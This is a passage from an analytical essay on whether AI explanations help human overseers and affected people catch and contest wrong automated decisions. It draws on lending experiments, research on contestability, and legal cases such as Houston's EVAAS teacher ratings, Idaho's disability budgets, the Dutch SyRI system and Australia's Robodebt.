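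The study looked particularly at people who gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent were less likely to do this. But people who found the AI more transparent generally also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and each of these made them more likely to accept wrong advice. In the statistical model, the direct effect of perceived transparency was −0.26, the effect through trust was +0.21 and the effect through responsibility was +0.22, for a total of +0.17. On balance, people who found the AI more transparent followed more of its bad advice.

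This evidence is weaker than it looks because Matschak and colleagues could randomly assign who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent. People who tend to trust computers may also be more likely to call them transparent and follow their advice. The correlation between actually seeing an explanation and accepting wrong advice was only about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. An AI that is wrong half of the time is also far less accurate than any a bank would use.

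The finding on responsibility still matters for accountability. Lima and colleagues feared that explanations could shift blame from designers to the algorithm or the affected person. Here the overseers themselves shifted part of the responsibility to the AI. An overseer who feels that the AI is responsible for an outcome has less reason to check it and may struggle to tell a court why they approved it, and a measure of accuracy would not show either problem.

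Explanations can also change how people see their own abilities. *Knowing (not) to know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less confident when an explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own. This loss of confidence can correct overconfidence, but it can also unsettle people who were doing well. It also affects whether people hand the decision to the AI.

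### Loan officers who would rather not know

In all of these experiments, the researchers showed people the explanation, but an overseer at work can often choose whether to open it. Chan (2026) studied that choice in *Preference for Explainable AI*, an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. The participants were members of the public (2,512 of them, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*), but the loans were real and worth $10,000 each.

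Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. According to the experiment's public registration (Chan, 2025), participants decided whether to approve both loans or only one. Before deciding, they could look at the AI's prediction, and many could also choose to see an explanation of it.

Chan randomly varied how participants earned their bonus. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed $0.50, and the other could earn $1.00 depending on whether the loan was repaid. The second group had the same financial interest as the lender.

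Some explanations revealed that the AI had marked a borrower down for being female or non-white. Participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI, even though its recommendation was the more profitable one. An explanation can therefore help an overseer object to the grounds for a decision, but this could count as a failure if overseers are judged on accuracy. If the borrower is less likely to repay, as the AI predicts, a loan officer who overrules it makes a worse prediction but may also prevent discrimination that American credit law forbids.

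Many participants never looked at the explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking for unfairness, these participants were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

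To test whether people avoided explanations just to save time, Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. The gap between the two groups almost vanished. It also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial. So people avoided explanations mainly when they might learn something uncomfortable about race or sex, which Chan calls willful ignorance. Someone who has not seen that the AI penalises women can follow its advice and collect the bonus with less guilt.

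Participants were recruited online and could earn a bonus of at most a dollar. A professional loan officer would have more money at stake, but might also fear a discrimination claim or have a duty to read the explanation. The experiment does not show which of these would have the stronger effect. It does show that people may not use an explanation they are offered, and that pay can affect whether they do. Organisations may also have reasons for not wanting to know what an explanation would reveal.

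In a second experiment, Chan tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. An AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

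This should have made the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation could show what had triggered the AI's warning. The participant now knew that the warning was mistaken if the gap had triggered it, but still stood if something else had. Yet people were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step.

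That is a problem for a common argument for human oversight, that people know things the model doesn't. Some evidence supports this argument. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more to the profits achieved by the AI's recommendations when they gathered information that wasn't in the figures, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. But to correct a model, overseers have to connect what they know with what the model did, and Chan's participants mostly failed to see that an explanation would help them do this.

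### When loan officers disagree at the right moment

The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

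ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* presents the research as a study of loan officers who were encouraged to question the AI. In the interview, Tian Lu explains that the researchers did this by varying whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who could see these factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree.

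In the experiment, evaluators were more likely to overrule the algorithm when its reasons looked inconsistent, and those decisions were more likely to be improvements. Suppose the invented lender's system recommends refusing an applicant but highlights her high income and ten years at the same address. A clerk can see that something is odd without knowing whether she will repay. Evaluators in the experiment who disagreed too often made things worse, because the algorithm was already highly accurate.

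Lu also distinguishes between approving somebody who later defaults and refusing somebody who would have repaid. The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lenders rarely discover wrongful refusals because they never see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so ordinary performance figures may not reflect an overseer's success in preventing them.

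Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, in which explanations worked best when evaluators also had plenty of information about the borrower. It reports that this combination made predictions more accurate and reduced gender bias. This result only partly fits the difference between the factory workers and the fraud analysts. The loan evaluators could not see the right answer either, but with a full file they could compare the algorithm's reasons with other facts.

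The fraud analysts also had detailed records and still gained nothing from explanations, so it would be too much to conclude that explanations work in lending. Their explanations listed the six most influential features, coloured green or red. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for the display to direct them to the relevant records. They wanted help with checking the case, which a ranking of features does not provide by itself.

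### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation can also require overseers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's explanation, and to give a reason if they then change their mind, as Matschak and colleagues recommend. A record of both judgments would let a court or regulator see how often the overseer deferred to the system, which they cannot tell from the final decision alone. This procedure would take extra time in every case, including the great majority in which the system is right.

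DWP never shows its employees the risk rating for a benefit advance, so they cannot rely on it too heavily. But they also cannot tell when the model referred a request to them for a bad reason, so they had no way to spot its weakness with claimants aged 35 and over.

Overseers also cannot correct decisions they never see. The retailer's software automatically approved about 82% of purchases and declined about 3%. The explanations shown to analysts did not help honest customers in that 3%, because no analyst reviewed their purchases.

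## Can affected people use an explanation to challenge a decision?

When no employee reviews a decision, the affected person may be the only one who can catch a mistake in it. She knows things about herself that aren't in the file, but she can only use them if she learns what the decision was based on.

In one version of the loan example, the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, so the refused applicant's score should be 440 instead of 380. The lender explains the refusal by comparing her with the average applicant, who scores 470. The table shows the attributions from this comparison beside those a correct file would have produced.

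| Input | File with the false record | Correct file |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −30 | +30 |
| Years at address | −40 | −40 |
| Score | 380 (refused) | 440 (approved) |

Years at the address counts most against her in both columns. If the lender gives only its main reason, she will learn that it was her short stay, which is accurate, so she has nothing to dispute. If it gives all three attributions, she may wonder why she lost 30 points for missed payments when she has never missed one. She would still have to ask what is in her file, because the figure doesn't show that.

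Counterfactuals are no more reliable here. Only the one about the missed payment would alert her to the false record, and a lender that wanted to give useful advice would probably leave it out because she could not act on it. A copy of her file would have shown her the mistake immediately.

### What makes a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that common explanation methods generally fail people who want to challenge a decision. They define a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is "normatively correct" if it approves somebody who would repay or refuses somebody who would not.

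The lender cannot know this in advance, so it estimates the probability of repayment and picks a threshold. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it follows from the true probability for people with her true data:

Approve if P(repays, given her true data) > threshold; otherwise refuse

The lender's actual decision can depart from this rule because its model estimates the probability badly or because its data about her are false. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it is wrong about whether she would repay, and epistemically contestable if her data don't justify it.

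A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively contestable. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and 100 applicants each have an 80% chance. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but about 80 would have repaid, and those refusals are normatively contestable. Nobody can tell at the time which ones they are. The applicant with the namesake has an easier case because she only has to prove that her true data put her above the lender's threshold, not that she will repay.

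Freiesleben and colleagues chose the decision-maker's own standards because most disputes never reach a court. The lender and the applicant negotiate instead, and it is awkward for a lender to reject its own principles. But this approach takes those principles for granted. An applicant who thinks it unfair to award ten points for every year at an address is objecting to the rule itself, which the definitions do not cover. To argue about the rule, she would need to know its purpose. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that explanations for affected people have mostly covered how a system processes its inputs, and much less its purpose and the values behind it.

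### A strange explanation may not prove a mistake

People judge explanations by rules of thumb. For example, they expect similar applicants to get the same answer and a higher income to help. When an explanation conflicts with such a rule, it looks to them like proof that the decision was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in the German data on 1,000 loans. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. The model is plainly flawed, but its mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

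Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a simple artificial case. Each applicant has a single figure between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone at 0.5 or above. A faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant refused at 0.2 learns that 0.26 would have been enough, and objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. She is right, but both should have been refused. They call the decision about her "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near her case, though not necessarily in it.

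A conflict with a LIME explanation can prove even less. For somebody at 0.6, the faulty model's estimate falls as the figure rises, although the true probability goes up. LIME would show this accurately. Yet the model is right to approve everybody between 0.5 and 0.7, so only its probabilities are wrong in that range, not its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts about a person that are enough to determine the model's decision. An applicant may believe that her savings should decide the outcome and learn that the model refuses almost everybody with her account status and length of loan. Again, the model must be wrong about somebody like her, but its decision about her may be correct.

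All of this assumes that the rule of thumb is correct, and often it isn't. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are otherwise.

The proofs are sound, but the German example also shows how much other information would help an applicant. The tree was right in 68% of the test cases. Approving everyone would have been right in 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks. Freiesleben and colleagues' error rates imply that the tree refused about 70 of the 200 people in the test group, and that about 37 of those 70 were good risks. A refused applicant who knew this would have a much better argument for a second look than one who knew only that asking for 38 more would have worked. No sensible lender would use such a poor model, but an applicant can't tell how poor the model is from an explanation of her own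 case.

### What evidence should reverse a decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues identify false data, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model ignored as evidence that can justify reversal.

False data give the clearest grounds for a challenge. The applicant shows that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender reruns its formula, and her score comes to 440. To keep refusing her, the lender would have to question its own formula. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data a decision-maker holds about them and to have "what-if access", the ability to try a limited number of other inputs and see the results. What-if access helps because many errors don't affect the decision. If the missed payment really were hers but the file showed one year at her address instead of two, correcting it would raise her score from 370 to 380, and the lender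 would still refuse her.

Models disagree because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 40 are. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model picked at random from this process has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

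However, that 40% applies to the choice of a model, before anybody knows its output, and does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If she would be a bad risk, the 40 models that approve her are wrong and the refusal is correct. Disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to look at her application more closely, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan. The lender may also have good grounds for preferring one of the models, an exception that Freiesleben and colleagues allow.

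Freiesleben and colleagues call facts that the model ignored "overruling evidence". A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant who missed a payment might show that she was in hospital at the time and has paid every bill since. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender knows the true probabilities with and without the extra facts. In practice, the lender rarely has a model that includes those facts. The applicant must therefore persuade an employee that her hospital stay matters, which gives an advantage to people who argue well.

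Providing all this would be expensive, since the lender would have to train extra models, answer queries and read whatever applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues admit this, but reply that an organisation that cannot support people who want to challenge a decision should perhaps not automate it. They also say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to this evidence already.

### When an explanation is enough

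Now suppose the lender's formula gives men 30 extra points. The applicant, a woman with 380 points, learns that she would have been approved if she were a man. She doesn't have to show that she would repay, or that the model is inaccurate. Even if women in her position repaid less often, the law would forbid the lender to refuse her for that reason. The counterfactual is about her own decision, not a similar person's, and it may be all she needs to challenge the refusal.

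Freiesleben and colleagues leave out objections of this kind because fairness researchers have already discussed them at length. Their conclusion that explanations are not enough therefore applies to mistakes in prediction but not to discrimination, which is one of the most important grounds for challenging a decision.

An absurd factor is harder to classify. If the applicant would have passed by pressing the button ten seconds later, the refusal might still be right by luck, but the lender can no longer defend how it reached that decision. She deserves a new decision, though not necessarily a loan.

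Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, allow for such cases by distinguishing evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies overturning the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues require grounds to reverse the decision. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. The person who would have been approved for a loan of 1,382 has a strong case for a review but a weak case for overturning the decision.

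Even by the lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about the counterfactuals organisations now provide. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results. He would need to know that a better result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness explained his result and had no bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported him, but another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

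An organisation can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change could tell him about the year of experience and never mention race. That explanation would be accurate, and useful if he applied again, but it would hide his grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change.

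Checking for every forbidden factor is a lot of work because factors can combine. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three characteristics, each switched to one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Another of their examples suggests that an explanation can be useful without being evidence of a mistake. A hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. This sounds reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't fit him. His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.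 The counterfactual doesn't prove anything, but he can see from it that his diagnosis is the fact to bring up. Most patients would need a doctor's help to make the connection.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor tool for detecting false data. They describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error only if she happened to receive a counterfactual about that ratio. The bank could simply ask her to check her file.

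### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose that affected people should ask the model several questions of their own, with a case worker's help. This is close to what-if access. Each query produces a counterfactual, but the applicant chooses which one. She could ask what her score would be with no missed payments, learn that it would be 440, and take the result to the lender along with her bank statements. The two papers therefore recommend similar things, although one is much more critical of explanations than the other.

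Answering queries can reveal the lender's model. The invented applicant knows that her score is 380. If the lender returned exact scores, she could change one detail at a time, adding 1,000 euros to her income (384 points), removing the missed payment (440) or adding a year at her address (390). Those three answers reveal every weight in the formula, and she could then work out the 300 points that everybody starts with. A more complex model would take many more queries, but the danger is the same, and outsiders may also be able to infer personal information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, although this makes it more likely that somebody will miss the one that matters. A lender could reduce the risk by answering only "approved" or "refused", which would still have been enough for the applicant with the namesake.

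People who can make only a few queries need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the affected person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them are relevant. A doctor knows what to ask her. A case worker who had seen earlier complaints about the same model could help in a similar way, and might have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote leave open how much an organisation should have to spend on case workers.

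They also assume that the decision is fully automated. An applicant could query the model any number of times without learning what an employee did with its score.

Both papers rely on proofs and examples, and neither tests its proposals on affected people. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by planting a false entry in each participant's file, giving each participant an attribution, a counterfactual, five queries or the file itself, and counting how many in each group find the entry. The group given the file would probably find it most often, at least among people who know their own history well.

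### Do explanations discourage appeals?

An explanation may also affect whether people try to challenge a decision at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, their average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was:

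| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Participants who got an explanation were also more confident that the process was reliable (4.22 against 2.82 on a seven-point scale). The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

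The effect is large, but the average participant still scored above the middle of the scale and so leaned towards appealing. Participants also reported only what they would intend to do in an imagined case. Someone who has really lost in court has to consider legal fees, deadlines and the chance of winning, and may have a lawyer's advice. More importantly, participants had no history of their own to compare with the explanation, so they couldn't notice, for example, that a missed payment belonged to somebody else. The experiment could therefore detect any reassurance that an explanation provides, but was unlikely to detect cases where an explanation exposes a mistake and makes somebody more determined to appeal.

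In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer varied how transparent an AI system was and whether it decided in the participant's favour. The outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the system fair, trusted it and accepted it. Some people who appeal without an explanation may therefore be appealing only because they dislike the result, and a court loses little if an explanation persuades them that the decision was right.

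Whether a fall in appeals is welcome depends on who stops appealing. Imagine that 1,000 people lose their cases, 200 of them wrongly, and that half of each group appeals when nobody explains the decision. Explanations could then reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 350 in very different ways:

| | Wrongly decided cases appealed | Rightly decided cases appealed | Share of appeals that deserve to succeed |
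|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Explanations help people recognise mistakes | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| Explanations only reassure people | 70 | 280 | 20% |

If explanations help people recognise mistakes, the court hears fewer appeals and corrects more of its errors. Appeals fall just as much if explanations only reassure people, but then 30 wrongly treated people give up a case they should have won. The court could not tell these outcomes apart by counting appeals alone.

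The experiments on overseers give some reason to fear that explanations merely reassure people. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) likewise found that explanations did not help people trust an AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. Affected people might do better, because they know facts about themselves that a user of AI advice does not, but this helps only if the explanation mentions those facts. In the loan example, the main reason was the short stay at the address, which would have reassured the applicant that the lender had its facts right.

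An explanation doesn't have to accurately describe how the AI worked to reassure people. A participant who imagines a court case can't check its accuracy, so a plausible invention might have made her feel just as respected. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a court's decision. Doing so helps the court correct errors and respects the dignity of the people in the case. An explanation that makes people feel respected may seem to serve their dignity, but if it also leaves them less likely to find a real mistake, it makes errors harder to correct. If the explanation isn't true, it arguably fails to respect their dignity too.

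No study seems to have given real applicants or litigants different explanations and counted how many appealed. A lender or public body could run one by assigning explanations at random, and it should record both how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. The success rate should rise, as it does in the table, if explanations help people recognise mistakes, and stay about the same if they only reassure people.

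That comparison works only if the people who hear the appeals can recognise a mistake. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes appeals in which reviewers have no clear criteria and can decide as they like. If reviewers confirm nearly every decision, few appeals will succeed, whatever people learn beforehand. The success rate also leaves out people who never appeal. To find out how many of them had a good case, the organisation would have to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions against the original records.

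## What happened when real systems were challenged?

Ordinary appeals rarely leave a public record, but lawsuits and official inquiries do. For *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 legal cases about algorithms. He argues that people who challenge a decision need evidence much more than an explanation.

Stewart uses the term "evidence access" for a challenger's ability to check the inputs, the outputs, the system's logic or comparable cases. An applicant who learns that a missed payment led to her refusal has an explanation, and she also has evidence if she can see the entry in her file and the scores of similar applicants.

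### 168 legal cases

Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' announcements, academic surveys and press investigations for cases from 2012 to 2025. Stewart included only cases in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision against identifiable people and somebody formally challenged it. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the challenger, a court order or a regulator's finding.

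| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full or partial access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without access won 1 of 11. All six failed challenges with full access were claims against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what users post. The only success without access came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from benefits after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

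Stewart also rated the explanations people had received. High-quality explanations named specific factors with their weights or thresholds, while partial ones gave only general categories.

| Explanation | Success with evidence access | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

On these figures, the quality of the explanation made no difference once people had evidence, and four people or groups with good explanations but no evidence all lost. But four cases are so few that, even if each had an even chance of success, all four would fail about one time in 16. Nearly everyone with access to the evidence won, so a good explanation had almost no room to improve the result. An explanation might also have helped some people earlier by showing them which evidence to ask for, and a comparison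 among people who already have the evidence can't detect that.

Selection is a larger problem, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Strong cases may therefore get the evidence and also win, without the evidence causing the win. Many cases without access are also unresolved. If all 17 unresolved cases succeeded, the success rate without access would be 64%.

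The coding also raises doubts. Stewart did all of it alone. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later produced the same rating for evidence access in 47 of them, which shows consistency, but a second person might have judged the cases differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claim was vague. Stewart could therefore have recorded partial access because the challengers made a good claim, even though access is supposed to explain why they won.

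The counts of failures without access also differ, with 10 in the first table, 12 in the analysis of explanations and 13 in the full list of cases. Stewart discusses the lost cases against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the full list records all three as having no access. These discrepancies make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't close the gap, because the success rate without access is between 7% and 9% on any of the three counts. Some of the successes, such as a settlement with DoorDash over tips and an order against Bank of America over fees, also have little to do with automated decisions about people.

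People who challenged automated systems rarely won without evidence they could check. Finding out what that evidence contributed requires looking at individual cases.

### Houston's teacher scores

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS. As the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes it, the system compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

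Teacher's index = estimated effect on pupils' progress ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's pupils fell three points short of the average, a standard error of 1.50 would give her an index of −2.00 and place her in the second-lowest category. Reducing the standard error to 1.49 would change her index to −2.01 and move her to the lowest. In 2012 the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

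Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report and a list of the pupils who counted towards their score. They didn't receive the test data or the code behind the calculation. SAS treated its program as a trade secret and wouldn't show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The district admitted that teachers couldn't recalculate their own scores. An expert working for the teachers couldn't recalculate them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would.

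Finding a mistake in her score wouldn't have helped a teacher much. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher could be sure of her own score only if everyone else's was right too.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017 the court allowed their main claim to proceed, relying on a 1982 judgment about two air traffic controllers. Their employer had dismissed them for using drugs, after the laboratory samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough and that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, a teacher who might lose her job over a score had to be able to check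 it. (The Wisconsin Supreme Court had recently been more lenient in State v. Loomis, which concerned a secret risk score that was only one factor in a sentence.)

The teachers established a right to check the calculation because they could not otherwise have found any score that SAS had miscalculated. The court didn't identify any such score in its ruling. The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable and biased to be a rational measure of teaching. The court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

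In October 2017 the district settled. According to the union's announcement, reposted by the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

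The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the lawsuit was not solely responsible for the change. But the district was still considering similar systems, and the settlement stopped it from dismissing people based on another score they couldn't check. An employee of a private company could not have relied on the same argument, because the constitutional right to due process binds only public bodies.

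### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho used a much simpler system to decide how much care it would fund for adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were in the programme, which is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor recorded how much help each person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, and software converted the answers into dollars. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for a woman it calls K.C.:

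$24,476.75 starting amount − $3,190.68 for her age + $8,881.87 for her living situation = $30,167.94

Further additions and deductions produced her final budget. This calculation is an interpretable model, like the invented lender's formula. The state attached the completed calculation to people's budget notices.

But the notices didn't explain why a person's budget had fallen since the previous year. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes the judge as writing in 2014 that people learned only that several factors "may have affected" their budget. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented them. Even a full explanation of this year's budget doesn't show why it is lower than last year's. Courthouse News Service reports that the state had reduced the benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476, so people could lose money even if their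 needs hadn't changed.

In 2016 the court rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. An assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement, such as in someone's ability to dress, without naming the person or document she had relied on. The person being assessed would know which input had lowered the budget but have no way to dispute it.

The participants' lawyers found the larger faults only after obtaining the data behind the formula. According to the court, the state had built the formula from 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, because the rest had errors or gaps. One record gave a person a budget of $24 million. The lawyers also learned that state staff expected the formula to give too little to between 10% and 15% of people, or 360 to 540 people in a programme of 3,600. The state had never checked how many people it underfunded. Staff had once reviewed budgets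 on request and raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state had then abolished these reviews.

Even a complete explanation of one person's budget would include none of this. K.C. could have checked every line of her budget calculation without learning that the dollar amounts came from badly damaged records.

People could still appeal, but a manager would raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, and no written rule defined that. If she refused, she gave no reasons. Many participants couldn't read the notice, let alone gather medical reports and call witnesses. A manager replied "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without family or an advocate could appeal.

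The state also barred people from using the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher feared lost sales and "teaching to the test", meaning people might learn which answers would get them more money. The court decided that the risk of wrongful cuts was more serious. It suggested that the state could show people only the relevant pages and forbid them to share those pages.

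The lawsuit began in 2012, and an early injunction restored the old budgets while the case continued. In 2016 the court ordered the state to plan how it would improve the formula, test it regularly, define "health and safety" and find every participant a capable helper for appeals. It awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, or about $111 per participant. That work included investigating the formula, which the court considered crucial to their success. The amount per participant supports Citron's argument that an expensive investigation can be worthwhile if it corrects a fault affecting everyone, but no participant could have paid the whole bill alone.

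The participants won, but they still didn't have a reliable system. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had not introduced a fair replacement by 2024. That year, the court appointed a special master, an official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work.

### The Dutch fraud system that the court could not inspect

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data from different public bodies, including data on work, housing, debts and benefits. The government described its method to The Hague District Court as simple. Each warning sign was worth points, and less common signs were worth more. If someone's total reached a threshold, an analyst checked the result, and the system could then produce a report that the person deserved investigation.

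The government did not tell people when it had produced such a report about them, though they could ask to see the register. Most of those affected therefore had no decision to contest. Instead, several civil rights groups, two writers and later a trade union sued, arguing that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

The government refused to disclose SyRI's warning signs or scoring model, even to the judges, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges wrote that they therefore could not tell whether the government's description of the system was correct. They provisionally accepted that SyRI didn't use more advanced machine learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

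In February 2020 the court ruled the law invalid because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link data to fight it. But the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would treat poor people or immigrants as suspicious. Without seeing the model, they could not assess whether the safeguards against that risk were adequate.

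The government had to justify SyRI's intrusion into private life, and its secrecy about the system made that impossible. The challengers did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. As in Houston, the challenge succeeded because nobody could check the system. Stewart nevertheless lists SyRI as a success with full evidence access. The judgment suggests it belongs among the cases without access, and moving it there would raise that group's success rate from 1 of 11 to 2 of 12, or 17%.

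The correction affects the argument more than the percentage. Lack of evidence usually harms the person who must prove a fault, but it can harm the organisation if the law requires the organisation to show that its system is acceptable. The court also left the government an alternative to publishing the model, since other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy. It did not specify these safeguards, but one might be an independent body with access to the model.

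### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was hard to stop even though its method was simple, which suggests that complexity is not the main obstacle to accountability. The scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. It took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare office.

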